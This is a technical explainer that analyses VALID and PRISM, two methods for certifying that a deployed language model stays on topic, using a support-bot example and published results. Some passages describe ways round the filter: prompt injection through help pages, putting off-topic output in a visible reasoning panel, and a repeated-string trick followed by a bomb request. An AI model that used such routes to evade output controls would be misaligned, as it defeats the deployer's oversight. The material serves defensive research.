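If the guide's average surprise is above k, the limit shrinks with every additional token. If it equals k, the limit stays at T_max at any length, which makes it vacuous because T_max is at least 1. If it is below k, the limit grows with length.

### The support bot in numbers

Suppose the internet provider sets k to 4 bits per token and allows one try. The base model is fluent on any subject, so its average surprise is 1 bit per token whether it is explaining a router or writing Python. The guide model has learned only support language, so its average surprise is 3 bits per token for a support answer and 9 for a program. These figures are invented for illustration. The log ratio per token is the guide model's surprise minus the base model's.

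| | Support answer | Python program |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's surprise, bits per token | 1 | 1 |
| Guide model's surprise, bits per token | 3 | 9 |
| Log ratio per token | 2 | 8 |
| Test at k = 4 | Passes | Fails |
| Limit for a string of N tokens | 2^N | 2^(−5N) |
| Limit for 2 tokens | 4 | About 0.001 |
| Limit for 10 tokens | 1,024 | About 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Limit for 100 tokens | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ |

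The limits on support answers are above 1, so they exclude nothing, as the provider would want. The limits on off-topic text are much weaker when the text is short. A 100-token program is practically impossible, but "Buy gold", if it were two tokens with the same surprise per token, would have a limit of about one in a thousand.

The provider's target, worked out earlier, was a limit of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ on the probability of each forbidden string in its list. With these surprise values, any off-topic string of eight or more tokens meets the target. Seven-token strings, at 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹, slightly exceed the limit.

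The table also shows why the attacker's task is difficult. The program fails because its log ratio is 8 and the system accepts at most 4. Nothing he types can change the guide's surprise of 9, so he needs a prompt that raises the base model's surprise from 1 to at least 5. After such a prompt, the base model would give the program's tokens an average probability of at most 1/32, and would write those particular 100 tokens with a probability of at most 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

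### More tries, fewer refusals

A good answer can fail by bad luck, for instance because the base model happened to choose an unusual phrase. Drawing again often helps. Write φ for the probability that the system rejects a single draft for a given prompt. It abstains only if it rejects every draft, so

probability of abstaining = φ^(T_max), and expected number of drafts = (1 − φ^(T_max))/(1 − φ).

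For an ordinary question with φ = 0.1 and up to five tries, the system abstains once in 100,000 times and needs 1.11 drafts on average. For an off-topic request with φ = 0.9, it abstains 59% of the time and needs 4.1 drafts on average. In the other 41% of cases it returns a draft that passed, which may well be a polite refusal.

Emde and colleagues also show that the exact probability that the system returns a string that passes is L(y | x) multiplied by this same expected number of drafts. (Their formula misprints the test as L(y | x) ≤ kG(y), but the proof that follows uses the correct test.) The factor T_max in the certificate is therefore the worst case, which occurs when nearly all the other drafts for a prompt are rejected. Nobody can calculate φ exactly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all the answers that fail, but the provider can estimate it by drawing many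 answers to the same prompt. If 100 out of 1,000 fail, φ is between about 8% and 12%, with 95% confidence.

In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues tried one to five draws. When k was above 2, five draws roughly halved the false rejection rate, the share of good answers refused. The formula would give a much larger drop if every medical question had the same φ: a rate of 10% would fall to 0.001%. The actual drop was probably smaller because some questions fail almost every time. If 5% of questions always failed and the rest failed about 5% of the time, one draw would refuse roughly 10% and five draws 5%. More draws can't help with the questions that always fail, which probably need a guide model that has learned from similar answers.

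Repeated tries weaken the certificate only slightly. Ten tries raise the limit by a factor of ten, which hardly matters when the limit is 10⁻¹⁵¹. The provider can also cancel the effect by lowering k by log₂(T_max)/N. With five tries, this reduction is 0.02 bits per token for a 100-token answer but 1.2 bits per token for a two-token answer, so short answers need a much larger adjustment. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the number of tries had little effect on ε, and they advise allowing as many tries as the acceptable delay permits.

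That advice is sound for the limit on a single string, but more tries also give off-topic drafts more chances to pass the test. If one off-topic draft in 100 passes, five tries let one through in nearly 5% of off-topic requests. The probability of each string stays within its limit, but the provider may care more about the total probability of an off-topic response.

Repeated tries also raise the provider's bill, because the base model may write up to five programs for a freeloader who ends up getting none. Using Kale's token estimates, and again assuming that one session in twenty is a freeloader's, with φ at 0.1 for support and 0.9 for programming, allowing five tries would double the total number of tokens the provider pays for. More than nine-tenths of the increase would come from drafts for freeloaders. The provider can avoid most of this expense by having the software abandon a draft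 as soon as its log ratio is far above the threshold, and abstain at once instead of trying again. The certificate still holds, because extra rejections never break it.

### Test the probability that the system actually uses

In line 3 of the proof, the base model draws y with probability L(y | x), and line 6 uses the same probability in the test. In a real system the two can easily differ, because most sampling software adjusts the model's probabilities before it picks a token but may report the unadjusted ones. Emde and colleagues made no such adjustments in their main experiments, so the problem did not arise. The consequences of other settings can be derived from the proof, but they are not results from either paper.

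Top-p sampling is a common setting. With p at 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, drops the rest, and scales up the kept probabilities to add up to 1. A token can end up with as much as 1/0.9 times its raw probability. An answer of N tokens can therefore be as much as 0.9^(−N) times more likely than its raw probability, a factor of about 38,000 for 100 tokens. A provider that tested raw probabilities and announced a limit of 10⁻¹¹ might have an actual limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷.

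A provider that knows about the problem can easily fix it by testing the adjusted probabilities, or by still testing the raw ones and adding log₂(1/0.9), about 0.15 bits, to k when it calculates the limit. The second fix raises the support bot's limit from 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁴⁸⁵, which is a small loss.

Temperature can cause a larger error. This setting raises each token's probability to the power of 1/temperature and then rescales the results, so a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. Suppose one token has a raw probability of 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each. After squaring and rescaling, the likeliest token has a probability of 0.83, or 1.67 times its raw value. If this happened at each of 100 tokens, the error would be a factor of about 10²². No small correction to k covers every case, so a system that uses any temperature other than 1 should test the adjusted probabilities.

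The guide model's temperature needs less care because VALID never samples from that model. The provider can choose whatever temperature makes the guide's scores most useful, as Emde and colleagues did in a toy task about sorting characters, provided the same temperature is used in the test and in the calculation of the limit.

### When the base model always picks the likeliest token

Some companies turn randomness off so that the same question always gets the same answer. The software then picks the most likely token at each step. This makes the raw probabilities misleading, because the system no longer samples from them. For any prompt, one answer has an actual probability of 1 and all others have 0.

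If the system tests the actual probability, log₂ L(y | x) is zero and the test becomes −log₂ G(y) ≤ kN, so the guide model's average surprise must be at most k. The system either always returns y after a given prompt or never does, so M(y | x) is 1 or 0. With one try, if the limit for y is below 1, M(y | x) cannot be 1, so it is 0 for every prompt. A second try would be pointless because it would produce the same draft.

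For the support bot, the program still fails because 9 is above 4, and it is now impossible rather than improbable for the system to output it. The support answer still passes, but by a smaller margin, because its 3 bits now count in full, whereas the system previously subtracted the base model's 1 bit. An on-topic answer with a guide surprise of 4.5 would pass under random sampling but fail here. Such answers often contain an unusual router model or a customer's street name. Those tokens are improbable under both models, and subtracting the base model's surprise would have compensated for this.

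Testing the raw probabilities instead would make the certificate false, because even the most likely token can have a low raw probability. If an attacker found a prompt after which the most likely token at every step had a raw probability of only 1/32, the program's raw surprise would be 5 and its log ratio would be 4, so it would pass. The system would then return the program every time, although the certificate limits the probability of that to 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

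A provider can also apply the stricter test, which requires a guide surprise of at most k, to a system that samples at random. Every string with a guide surprise above k then has a probability of zero, whatever the base model's settings. This again makes the system refuse more good answers that contain unusual words.

### What counts as the prompt, and what counts as the answer

Besides the customer's message, a support bot usually receives a system prompt, the earlier conversation, and often help pages or account details that the software has looked up. In the proof, x is everything the base model receives before it writes the answer. The limit holds for every x, so it still holds when someone has hidden instructions in a help page. The software only has to include all of x when it calculates L(y | x).

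Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can be treated as part of the prompt, so that the test uses the base model's probability of giving the answer y after both the customer's text and the reasoning. The limit then holds for each possible piece of reasoning, so it also holds for the overall probability of y, which is an average over all of them. But the guide model has not scored the reasoning, so the certificate doesn't cover it. If the website lets customers expand a panel to read the reasoning, an attacker can ask the model to write his program there. The certificate also doesn't cover anything else the model writes that leaves the system without passing the test, such as a search query or an email.

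The answer has to reach the customer exactly as the system tested it. If another program translates or shortens it afterwards, the certificate doesn't cover the version the customer reads. The final "Abstained" message should be fixed text, since a refusal written by the base model would be an untested answer. Some systems draw several answers and show the best one. The proof still holds as long as the shown answer passes the test and every draw counts towards T_max, because a string can be shown only if the base model drew it at least once.

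There is also a smaller discrepancy, because the proof applies to sequences of tokens but customers see text. Different sequences can sometimes produce the same text. For example, "router" might be one token or two. Each sequence has its own limit, so a limit on the visible text would be the sum of the limits for all the sequences that produce it.

VALID in its usual form requires the base model's probabilities. Both research teams ran their base models themselves, so they could calculate these directly. A provider that rents a model from another company has to check the service's current documentation before committing to it. The service must return the probability of each token it picked, not just a list of likely candidates, and specify whether that probability is calculated before or after temperature and top-p are applied. It must do this for the model and mode the provider intends to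 use, including any with hidden reasoning. If the service returns no probabilities, the provider can't use VALID in its usual form. The stricter test would still work, because it needs only the text of the answer and the provider's own guide model.

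## Training the guide model that stands for the domain

The usefulness of the certified limits depends on the guide model's scores. The internet provider needs a guide that gives high scores to sentences about routers and bills and very low scores to sentences about Python or painkillers. Emde and colleagues train a small model from scratch on on-topic text alone. Zhang and colleagues start from a model that already handles general English and train it to separate on-topic answers from off-topic ones, in a method called PRISM (Pretrained In-domain Score for Model certification). Both use the same accept-or-reject rule and differ only in the guide.

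### A small model trained only on the domain

A guide trained only on support conversations gives nearly every token of a Python program a low probability. Emde and colleagues saw this effect in the medical experiment, where the guide's log probability fell roughly linearly with answer length, and fell faster for off-topic answers than for medical ones.

Emde and colleagues trained the medical guide in two stages. It has 184 million parameters and the architecture of GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model. The guide first went through the 200,000 PubMedQA pairs 50 times. The base model, Llama-3-8B, then answered 100,000 of the same questions, and the guide went through those answers another 50 times. This second stage adapts the guide to the phrasing it will score in use. It also leaves out the questions, so the guide learns how probable an answer is on its own. The whole process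 took about two hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Emde and colleagues have released their medical guides, but the internet provider would have to train its own.

To test whether size matters, they trained two smaller guides in the same way. The table gives the median constriction ratio, as a power of ten, for off-topic answers written by the base model. This ratio is the base model's probability for a string divided by the certified limit, so 24 means the limit is 10²⁴ times lower than that probability. A negative number means the limit is higher.

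| Good answers refused | 27 million parameters | 60 million | 184 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −45 | −41 | −54 |
| 1% | −14 | −3 | −10 |
| 5% | 12 | 21 | 18 |
| 10% | 24 | 35 | 33 |
| 20% | 43 | 57 | 50 |
| 50% | 81 | 96 | 89 |

The smallest guide is usually the worst, often by around ten orders of magnitude, but the middle one does better than the largest in every row. Emde and colleagues suspect that the largest guide began to memorise its limited training data, but it still gave the best domain certificates, refusing the fewest good answers at a given ε. They conclude that larger guides tend to be better, but the evidence is not strong.

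The three guides differ in size more than their total parameter counts suggest, because each total includes a lookup table with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. If the guides use Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which fits the totals, the remaining layers have about 3, 11 and 85 million parameters. The largest guide's layers are therefore about eight times the size of the middle guide's. This increase gained very little, so a provider with fewer than 200,000 examples probably has no reason to go beyond the middle size.

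A guide this small has a limited understanding of meaning. Emde and colleagues expect that it usually can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They did not try larger models trained only on one domain, because such models are uncommon and a deployer with modest resources could learn little from the results about what to expect.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Zhang and colleagues think a guide trained from scratch is too weak for most deployers. A company may have only a few thousand good answers. Such a guide has to learn both English and the domain from them, whereas a pretrained model has already learned English.

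Zhang and colleagues' own figures only partly support their complaint about data. When they retrained VALID's guide on 5,000 PubMedQA examples, it caught 95.8% of off-topic answers and refused 2.4% of medical ones. The original guide, trained on 200,000 examples, caught 92.4% and refused 2.7%. They suggest that a model trained from scratch needs far more data before it improves steadily. Or separating medical answers from general ones may be easy enough to learn from 5,000 examples. The extra data did make the guide better at predicting medical text, since the best threshold fell from 8.4 to 4.8. But the median constriction ratio did not improve, so the guide must have assigned higher probability to off-topic answers too.

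A pretrained model has the opposite problem, because it predicts fluent text on any subject. Zhang and colleagues tried Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as a guide without further training. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen off-topic answer has a higher log ratio than a randomly chosen on-topic one. A perfect guide scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The untuned Llama scored 0.29, so it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The base model is given the question and the guide isn't, which probably helps the base model more with a technical medical answer than with general text.

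PRISM therefore needs off-topic examples, while VALID's guide does not. Zhang and colleagues used their two collections of about 20,000 answers each, one medical and one off-topic. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only about 5.6 million added parameters. Each guide took less than a day to train on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, so training time gives little reason to prefer either approach. In use, PRISM's guide is several times larger than VALID's, though still much smaller than the base model.

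### Four training objectives

A training objective, or loss, is a formula whose value training minimizes. Zhang and colleagues compared four losses. Below, avg_T means the average over on-topic training answers, and avg_F means the average over off-topic ones. G₀ is the pretrained model before this training.

Gradient ascent is the simplest:

loss = −avg_T[log G(y)] + avg_F[log G(y)]

Reducing this loss raises the probabilities of on-topic answers and lowers those of off-topic ones. The method comes from machine unlearning, where researchers try to remove particular material from a trained model. The loss can keep decreasing indefinitely because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data with this objective.

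Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also comes from unlearning, and it weakens the downward push as training proceeds:

loss = −avg_T[log G(y)] + (2/β) × avg_F[log(1 + (G(y)/G₀(y))^β)]

Here β is a setting, equal to 0.1 in the main experiments. The derivative of the second term with respect to log G(y) is 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = G(y)/G₀(y). It measures how strongly training pushes down the probability of an off-topic answer. At the start, r is 1 and the strength is 1, the same as under gradient ascent. Once the answer is 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable than at the start, r^β is 2⁻¹⁰ and the strength is about 0.002. For an answer of 100 tokens, a 2¹⁰⁰-fold drop is only one bit per token, so training nearly stops lowering the score long before it becomes extreme.

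Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train chatbots on people's preferences between two answers. PRISM pairs a random on-topic answer, y⁺, with a random off-topic one, y⁻:

loss = −avg[log σ(β log(G(y⁺)/G₀(y⁺)) − β log(G(y⁻)/G₀(y⁻)))]

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two answers counts, so the on-topic answer can also become less probable, as long as the off-topic one falls further. The training signal weakens much as it does under NPO. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 0.2% of its initial strength once the on-topic answer has gained a lead of 100 bits.

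Zhang and colleagues varied β for DPO, and the results fit these formulas. With β at 0.001, the scores could move further and the median constriction ratio rose from 48 to 892, but the guide refused 3.7% of good answers where it had refused 1.6%. With β at 0.5, the ratio fell to 9 and the guide refused 15.8% of good answers while catching only 78.5% of off-topic ones. (These ratios must be logarithms, since some of the published ones are negative, but the paper does not give the base.)

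The last objective turns the guide into a binary classifier. An added output layer produces one number, s(y), for the whole answer, and no token probabilities:

loss = −avg[z log σ(s(y)) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(s(y)))]

Here z is 1 for an on-topic answer and 0 for an off-topic one. The paper prints the first term without its logarithm, apparently by mistake. Training raises the scores of on-topic answers and lowers those of off-topic answers. An answer has little effect on training once the classifier labels it correctly with high confidence.

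### How well the guides detect off-topic answers

Zhang and colleagues first tested answers from the same sources as the training data, using the datasets' own answers and then the base model's answers to the same prompts. Two further tests used real chatbot conversations from sources absent from training: 1,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat, a collection of exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The last test used false medical answers. The table gives the AUC for each test.

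| Guide | Known sources, dataset answers | Known sources, base model's answers | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | False medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 0.286 | 0.264 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 0.841 |
| VALID, 20,000 examples | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.737 |
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 0.990 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.801 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.835 |
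| NPO | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.852 |
| DPO | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.860 |
| Classifier | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.924 |

On the first four tests, VALID does well and PRISM does slightly better. These small differences matter more for a certificate than they seem to, because AUC averages over all pairs of answers, while ε depends on the single worst off-topic string. A guide can rank 97% of pairs correctly and still give a few off-topic strings scores high enough to make ε too large to be useful.

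The classifier loses its lead in the column with the base model's own answers, which is the closest to real use. It refused 0.1% of the medical answers from the dataset but 8.6% of those the base model wrote. Gradient ascent's refusal rate rose only from 1.6% to 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the general drop in performance to the difference between the two kinds of text. Their training data may have made this worse for the classifier. PubMedQA's answers come from the abstracts of research papers, while chatbots wrote about 70% of the off-topic examples. A classifier trained on this mixture could learn to treat a chatbot's style as a sign that an answer is off-topic, and so refuse some good answers from the base model. This can't be the whole explanation, since the refusal rate of VALID's original guide rose from 2.7% to 9.4% without any off-topic training. Still, the internet provider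 can easily avoid the problem by having its base model write both the on-topic and the off-topic examples.

VALID's original guide often mistook mathematics for medicine, so Zhang and colleagues tested that separately. On 900 maths questions it caught 94.3% of the answers and refused 6.4% of good medical ones. The classifier caught them all and refused 0.1%. The classifier also caught all 100 of the maths problems disguised as medical stories, without refusing any good answers. Gradient ascent caught all 100 too and refused about 0.6% of the good ones. (The published table gives 6%, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

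PRISM's advantage is less consistent on other subjects and models. In the Shakespeare setup, VALID caught 95.2% of off-topic passages and refused 1.4% of genuine ones, the classifier made no errors, and DPO did slightly worse than VALID on both counts. Pretraining is therefore not enough without a suitable objective. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the Llama guide with Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model from another family. The classifier did as well as before, but gradient ascent refused 10.4% of good medical answers, up from 1.6%. They describe the method as robust to the choice of guide, which seems fair for the classifier but generous for gradient ascent. The main text also mentions experiments on code generation, which would matter to a provider worried about users getting free Python code, but the appendix it refers to reports only the Shakespeare results.

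### False answers in a medical style

For the test with false medical answers, Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat version of the base model, to write convincing explanations for them. VALID's original guide reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the untuned Llama and 0.92 for the classifier. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training from scratch on limited data makes a guide worse at handling meaning and facts.

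Oddly, the untuned Llama did worse than chance at telling medicine from other subjects, yet it beat both VALID guides at telling true medicine from false. Style may explain this better than knowledge of medicine. A Llama model wrote the false explanations, and the base model probably gives high probabilities to text from a closely related model. That raises the log ratio and makes rejection more likely, whether or not the explanation is true. The classifier could also benefit if it has learned to treat chatbot prose as off-topic. A fair control would have the same model write true explanations too, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

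Even if the 0.92 figure reflects medical knowledge, the classifier still ranks about one pair in 13 wrongly, which is too often to protect customers from false answers.

### Why gradient ascent gives such large constriction ratios

On off-topic answers from known sources, Zhang and colleagues report a median constriction ratio of 14,997 for the guide trained with gradient ascent, compared with 155 for VALID's original guide. Both values are logarithms, so the difference is enormous. Part of this difference comes directly from the training objective.

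Dividing the base model's probability for a string by its certified limit, which with one try is 2^(kN) × G(y), and taking the logarithm gives

log₂ L(y | x) − log₂ G(y) − kN.

The middle term is the negative logarithm of the guide's probability, and gradient ascent trains the guide to maximize this term on off-topic text. NPO and DPO stop moving the guide away from the pretrained model once it is far enough. Their median ratios are 94 and 48, lower than VALID's, although both detect off-topic answers slightly better than VALID does.

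If the guide gives a program a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, the system will practically never return it. But the provider's target was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per string, which a limit of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ already meets, so lowering the limit to 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ doesn't help the provider. Training for longer could raise the ratio further without changing any decision. The ratio can also rise while detection gets worse. With the Qwen guide, gradient ascent raised the median ratio to 25,831, but the guide refused more than six times as many good answers.

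The large ratios also depend on how closely the test data resembles the training data. On the false medical answers, gradient ascent's median ratio was only 4.3, below the classifier's 6.1 and DPO's 6.0.

### Text that resembles neither training set

A guide trained only on the domain gives low probabilities to all unfamiliar text, including kinds nobody thought to collect. PRISM's guides instead learn to separate two collections of text, so they could assign an answer that resembles neither collection to either one.

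A high threshold can make the limit useless. A guide with no information about language would give each of 128,000 tokens the same probability, which is a surprise of 17 bits per token. VALID's original guide had a threshold of 4.8 in one of the tests, so a ten-token string with a surprise of 17 bits per token would have a limit of 2^((4.8 − 17) × 10), or about 2 × 10⁻³⁷. In the maths test, the best threshold for gradient ascent was 149.2, which would give the same string a limit far above 1 and so exclude nothing. Only text that training had made extremely improbable would get a useful limit at that threshold.

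A provider doesn't have to accept such a high threshold. When a guide separates two sets of answers almost perfectly, a wide range of thresholds works about equally well, and Zhang and colleagues chose theirs based only on detection. They also found that gradient ascent could certify the maths answers at an ε of 10⁻²⁰ while refusing only about 2% of good medical answers. The provider should use the lowest threshold at which the bot still accepts enough of its good answers.

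PRISM classified conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat as off-topic without having been trained on them. This is somewhat reassuring, but these are ordinary conversations, and an attacker can ask for something stranger. Emde and colleagues consider a prompt that tells the base model to repeat a peculiar string of characters and then explain how to build a bomb. Because the string would be part of the answer, the guide would process it too, and it might raise the probability the guide gives to the words that follow. They reply that the guide was never trained on bomb-making instructions and is extremely unlikely to give them a high probability.

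That reply does not work for a pretrained guide, which has learned from general web text. PRISM's training may only suppress what the model knows about bombs or Python, and attackers have often recovered suppressed material from fine-tuned models. Each string's limit would still be correct, but the limit for a program with the right opening could be too high to help. Zhang and colleagues report no such attack. They argued that garbled text could be left out of the training data because a fluent base model would not produce it, but an attacker who asks for such text undermines that assumption.

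### Using a classifier's score in the proof

The certificate's formula contains G(y), the guide's probability for the answer, but the classifier gives each answer a score instead. The proof still works with this score because it only requires that G(y) isn't negative and doesn't depend on the prompt.

A much simpler filter, which blocks every answer on a fixed list, satisfies the same proof. For every prompt, listed strings have a limit of 0 and all others have a limit of 1. This certificate is valid but only restates the list. A certificate based on a classifier similarly turns the classifier's judgement of each string into a limit on that string.

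The provider loses a restriction that comes from real probabilities, which can't add up to more than 1. With one try, a string has a vacuous limit only if G(y) is at least 2^(−kN), and at most 2^(kN) strings of N tokens can have probabilities that high. With the support bot's threshold of k = 4, at most about 10¹² of the roughly 10⁵¹ possible ten-token strings can have vacuous limits. Those strings can include many bad ones, but the restriction holds without anyone having to collect examples of them. A classifier has no similar restriction and could give a high score to every string that starts with a friendly greeting. At a threshold of 17 or more, the restriction disappears even for ordinary language models, since 2^(17N) is about the total number of N-token strings.

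Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they turn the classifier's score into G(y), although they report values of ε and constriction ratios for it. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the classifier gives a raw score of 8 to a support answer and −8 to a Python program, and each is 100 tokens long with a surprise of 1 bit per token under the base model.

If the test used σ(s(y)), which is between 0 and 1 like a probability, it would probably depend more on how predictable an answer's wording is than on its subject. The support answer would get 0.9997 and the program 0.0003, a difference of about 11.5 bits in total, or 0.1 bits per token. The log-probability the base model assigns probably varies by more than that between two ordinary answers.

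The other option is to treat the raw score as a log probability per token, in bits. The log ratios per token are then −9 for the support answer and 7 for the program, and a threshold such as −1.1 separates them easily. Zhang and colleagues report that threshold for the classifier in two of their tests, so they may have done something like this, but that is a guess. The program's limit is 2⁻⁹¹⁰. If the provider doubled every score, the ranking of answers would stay the same, but the limit would fall to about 2⁻¹⁷¹⁰. The published ratios may also depend on how the scores are scaled. The classifier's median ratio was 3,217 with the Llama guide and 54,580 with Qwen, although the two detected off-topic answers almost equally well.

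A provider that uses a classifier should therefore publish the conversion along with ε, and the running system must use the same conversion in its test. If the system compares the raw score with a cutoff and someone later calculates ε with a different conversion, the proof doesn't apply.

The provider could also use both kinds of guide and return an answer only if it passes both tests. The lower of the two limits would then apply to each string. The small guide would keep unfamiliar text improbable, and the classifier would catch off-topic answers that resemble support conversations. The bot would also refuse any good answer that either guide rejects, and neither team has measured how many it would refuse.

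## Setting the threshold and measuring how many good answers it costs

After training the guide model, the internet provider still has to choose the threshold k. A lower k tightens the limit on off-topic answers but makes the bot refuse more good ones. A bot that refuses nearly everything can have a very low ε, so ε is of little use without the false rejection rate at the same k.

### Two ways to choose k

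The provider computes the log ratio per token for a few thousand on-topic answers, preferably written by the base model. For each string in D_F, it needs only the length and the guide model's score. It can then try any k in a spreadsheet without running the models again.

A developer can start by choosing the false rejection rate. If losing 10% of good drafts is acceptable, the developer sorts the on-topic log ratios and sets k so that a tenth of them lie above k. The developer then calculates the certified limit for every string in D_F, and the largest limit is ε.

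It can also start from ε, which is the order Emde and colleagues expect deployers to follow. They choose k and T_max to satisfy

max over D_F of (kN + log₂ T_max + log₂ G(y)) = log₂ ε.

Each string in D_F puts its own ceiling on k. If s is the guide's average surprise for the string, then log₂ G(y) = −sN, and the string meets the target when

k ≤ s − log₂(T_max/ε)/N.

The provider calculates this ceiling for every string and sets k to the lowest one. The false rejection rate is the share of on-topic answers with a log ratio above k.

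Both research teams also report results at the k with the largest gap between the share of off-topic answers refused and the share of on-topic answers refused. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but this choice of k doesn't depend on ε, so a provider with a target ε can't rely on it.

### The shortest forbidden strings usually decide

Suppose the provider's website accepts up to ten requests a second and its D_F contains 10,000 strings. To keep forbidden answers from that list to one a year on average, the provider needs the ε worked out earlier, 3.2 × 10⁻¹³, or about 2^(−41.5). Suppose also that the provider allows one try and that the guide's average surprise for off-topic text is again 9 bits per token. At k = 4, the limit for a forbidden string of N tokens is then 2^(−5N), so strings of nine or more tokens meet the target, while strings of eight narrowly miss it.

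Ten good support answers illustrate the effect on customers. Their log ratios, invented like the surprise values, are 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.9 and 4.6 bits per token. The table gives the highest k that meets the target, which depends on the shortest string in D_F.

| Shortest forbidden string | Highest permitted k | Good answers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.70 | 10 of 10 |
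| 6 tokens | 2.08 | 4 of 10 |
| 7 tokens | 3.07 | 1 of 10 |
| 9 tokens | 4.39 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 tokens | 4.85 | None |
| 20 tokens | 6.92 | None |

A single five-token string forces k so low that the bot becomes useless. The string has 45 bits of surprise under the guide, and the target uses 41.5 of them, leaving 3.5 bits, or 0.7 per token. A 100-token program has 900 bits of surprise, so the target hardly affects it. Relaxing ε only partly helps. At 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, the target for a quieter website, the five-token string still limits k to 1.98, and the bot refuses half of the ten answers.

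The ceiling depends on surprise as well as length, so a long string with unusually low surprise can have a lower ceiling than a short one. But a short string has little room for error.

If the provider deleted every string shorter than ten tokens from D_F, it could set k to 4.85 and refuse none of the ten answers. The five-token string would then have a limit of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, nearly two million times the target, but the reported ε would not reflect this.

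More honest remedies exist, although neither team has tested them. The proof allows a different threshold for each length, so the provider could use 0.7 for five-token answers and 4.85 for answers of ten tokens or more. Only short good answers would be affected. The provider could also keep a list of approved short replies, such as "Restart the router.", that always pass. Their limit becomes 1 and the limits on all other strings stay the same, because returning an approved reply only makes later tries less likely. Training the base model to answer in full sentences would also help.

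### VALID's results in three domains

The table shows how Emde and colleagues set up their three tests. In two of them, the base model is Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

| | Shakespeare | Computer-science news | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on the plays | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on the news | Llama-3-8B |
| Guide model's parameters | 33.7 million | 109.3 million | 184 million |
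| On-topic test data | Unseen passages | Unseen newsgroup posts | 1,000 PubMedQA pairs |
| Off-topic test data | Film reviews, general sentences, an old Bible | Posts on other subjects, plus the Shakespeare test's off-topic texts | Non-medical SQuAD answers |
| Answer length | 128 tokens | 128 tokens | Mostly short, at least 10 tokens |

In the Shakespeare and news tests, the first 128 tokens of a passage served as the prompt and the next 128 as the answer. In the main analysis, the medical answers also came from the datasets, not from the base model.

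With k set to refuse 10% of on-topic answers, at least 95% of the off-topic answers in every domain had an atomic limit below 10⁻¹⁰. This is a real restriction, because a user can often raise the probability that an ordinary chatbot produces a passage close to 1 by telling it to repeat the passage. But the limit is much easier to achieve for long answers. It corresponds to about 33 bits, so the guide's surprisal has to exceed k by only 0.26 bits per token for a 128-token answer, compared with 3.3 bits per token for a ten-token answer. The medical result is therefore the most impressive of the three.

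The other 5% of strings matter more for the domain certificate, because the worst of them determines ε. In the medical test, Emde and colleagues reached an ε of 10⁻⁵ with a single try at a false rejection rate of 15%. At a rate of 10%, ε must have been larger. Since 95% of the strings were already below 10⁻¹⁰ at that rate, the few worst strings weakened the certificate by at least five orders of magnitude.

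They call the 15% figure remarkable, which is fair for a first result. But a customer service system would lose about one good draft in seven, which would be hard to accept, although extra tries would recover some of them. An ε of 10⁻⁵ is also much looser than the 10⁻⁹ they recommend for a service with ten requests a second. At that traffic, an attacker who sent every request could get one particular forbidden string about 3,000 times a year without violating the certificate.

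The data filtering described earlier also lowered the reported values of ε. Leaving out ambiguous SQuAD answers is fair, but leaving out answers under ten tokens also removed the kind of string that raised ε in the support bot's table. The news data uses the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum, so strictly speaking, the certificate covers D_F without its most extreme strings. A provider that excludes strings should publish them along with their limits.

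### How the certified benchmark works

Emde and colleagues devised a score that combines correctness with acceptance, because a false rejection rate doesn't measure whether the remaining answers are right. They applied it to the PubMedQA benchmark. Each of its 1,000 items has a background passage, a question, a correct label (yes, no or maybe) and a longer written answer.

The test gives the base model the background and the question, and takes the most probable of the three labels as the model's prediction. VALID separately checks the written answer from the dataset, with k set to achieve the chosen ε on D_F. An item counts as correct only if the predicted label is right and the written answer passes.

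The base model scored 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with ε set to 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% with ε set to 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 73.4 shows that, of the questions the base model got right, VALID accepted the written answers to 91% at 10⁻⁵ and 65% at 10⁻¹⁰. The project page by Emde and colleagues describes the model at 10⁻¹⁰ as still having enough freedom to answer medical questions correctly. That description is generous, because the model loses about a third of its correct answers at that setting.

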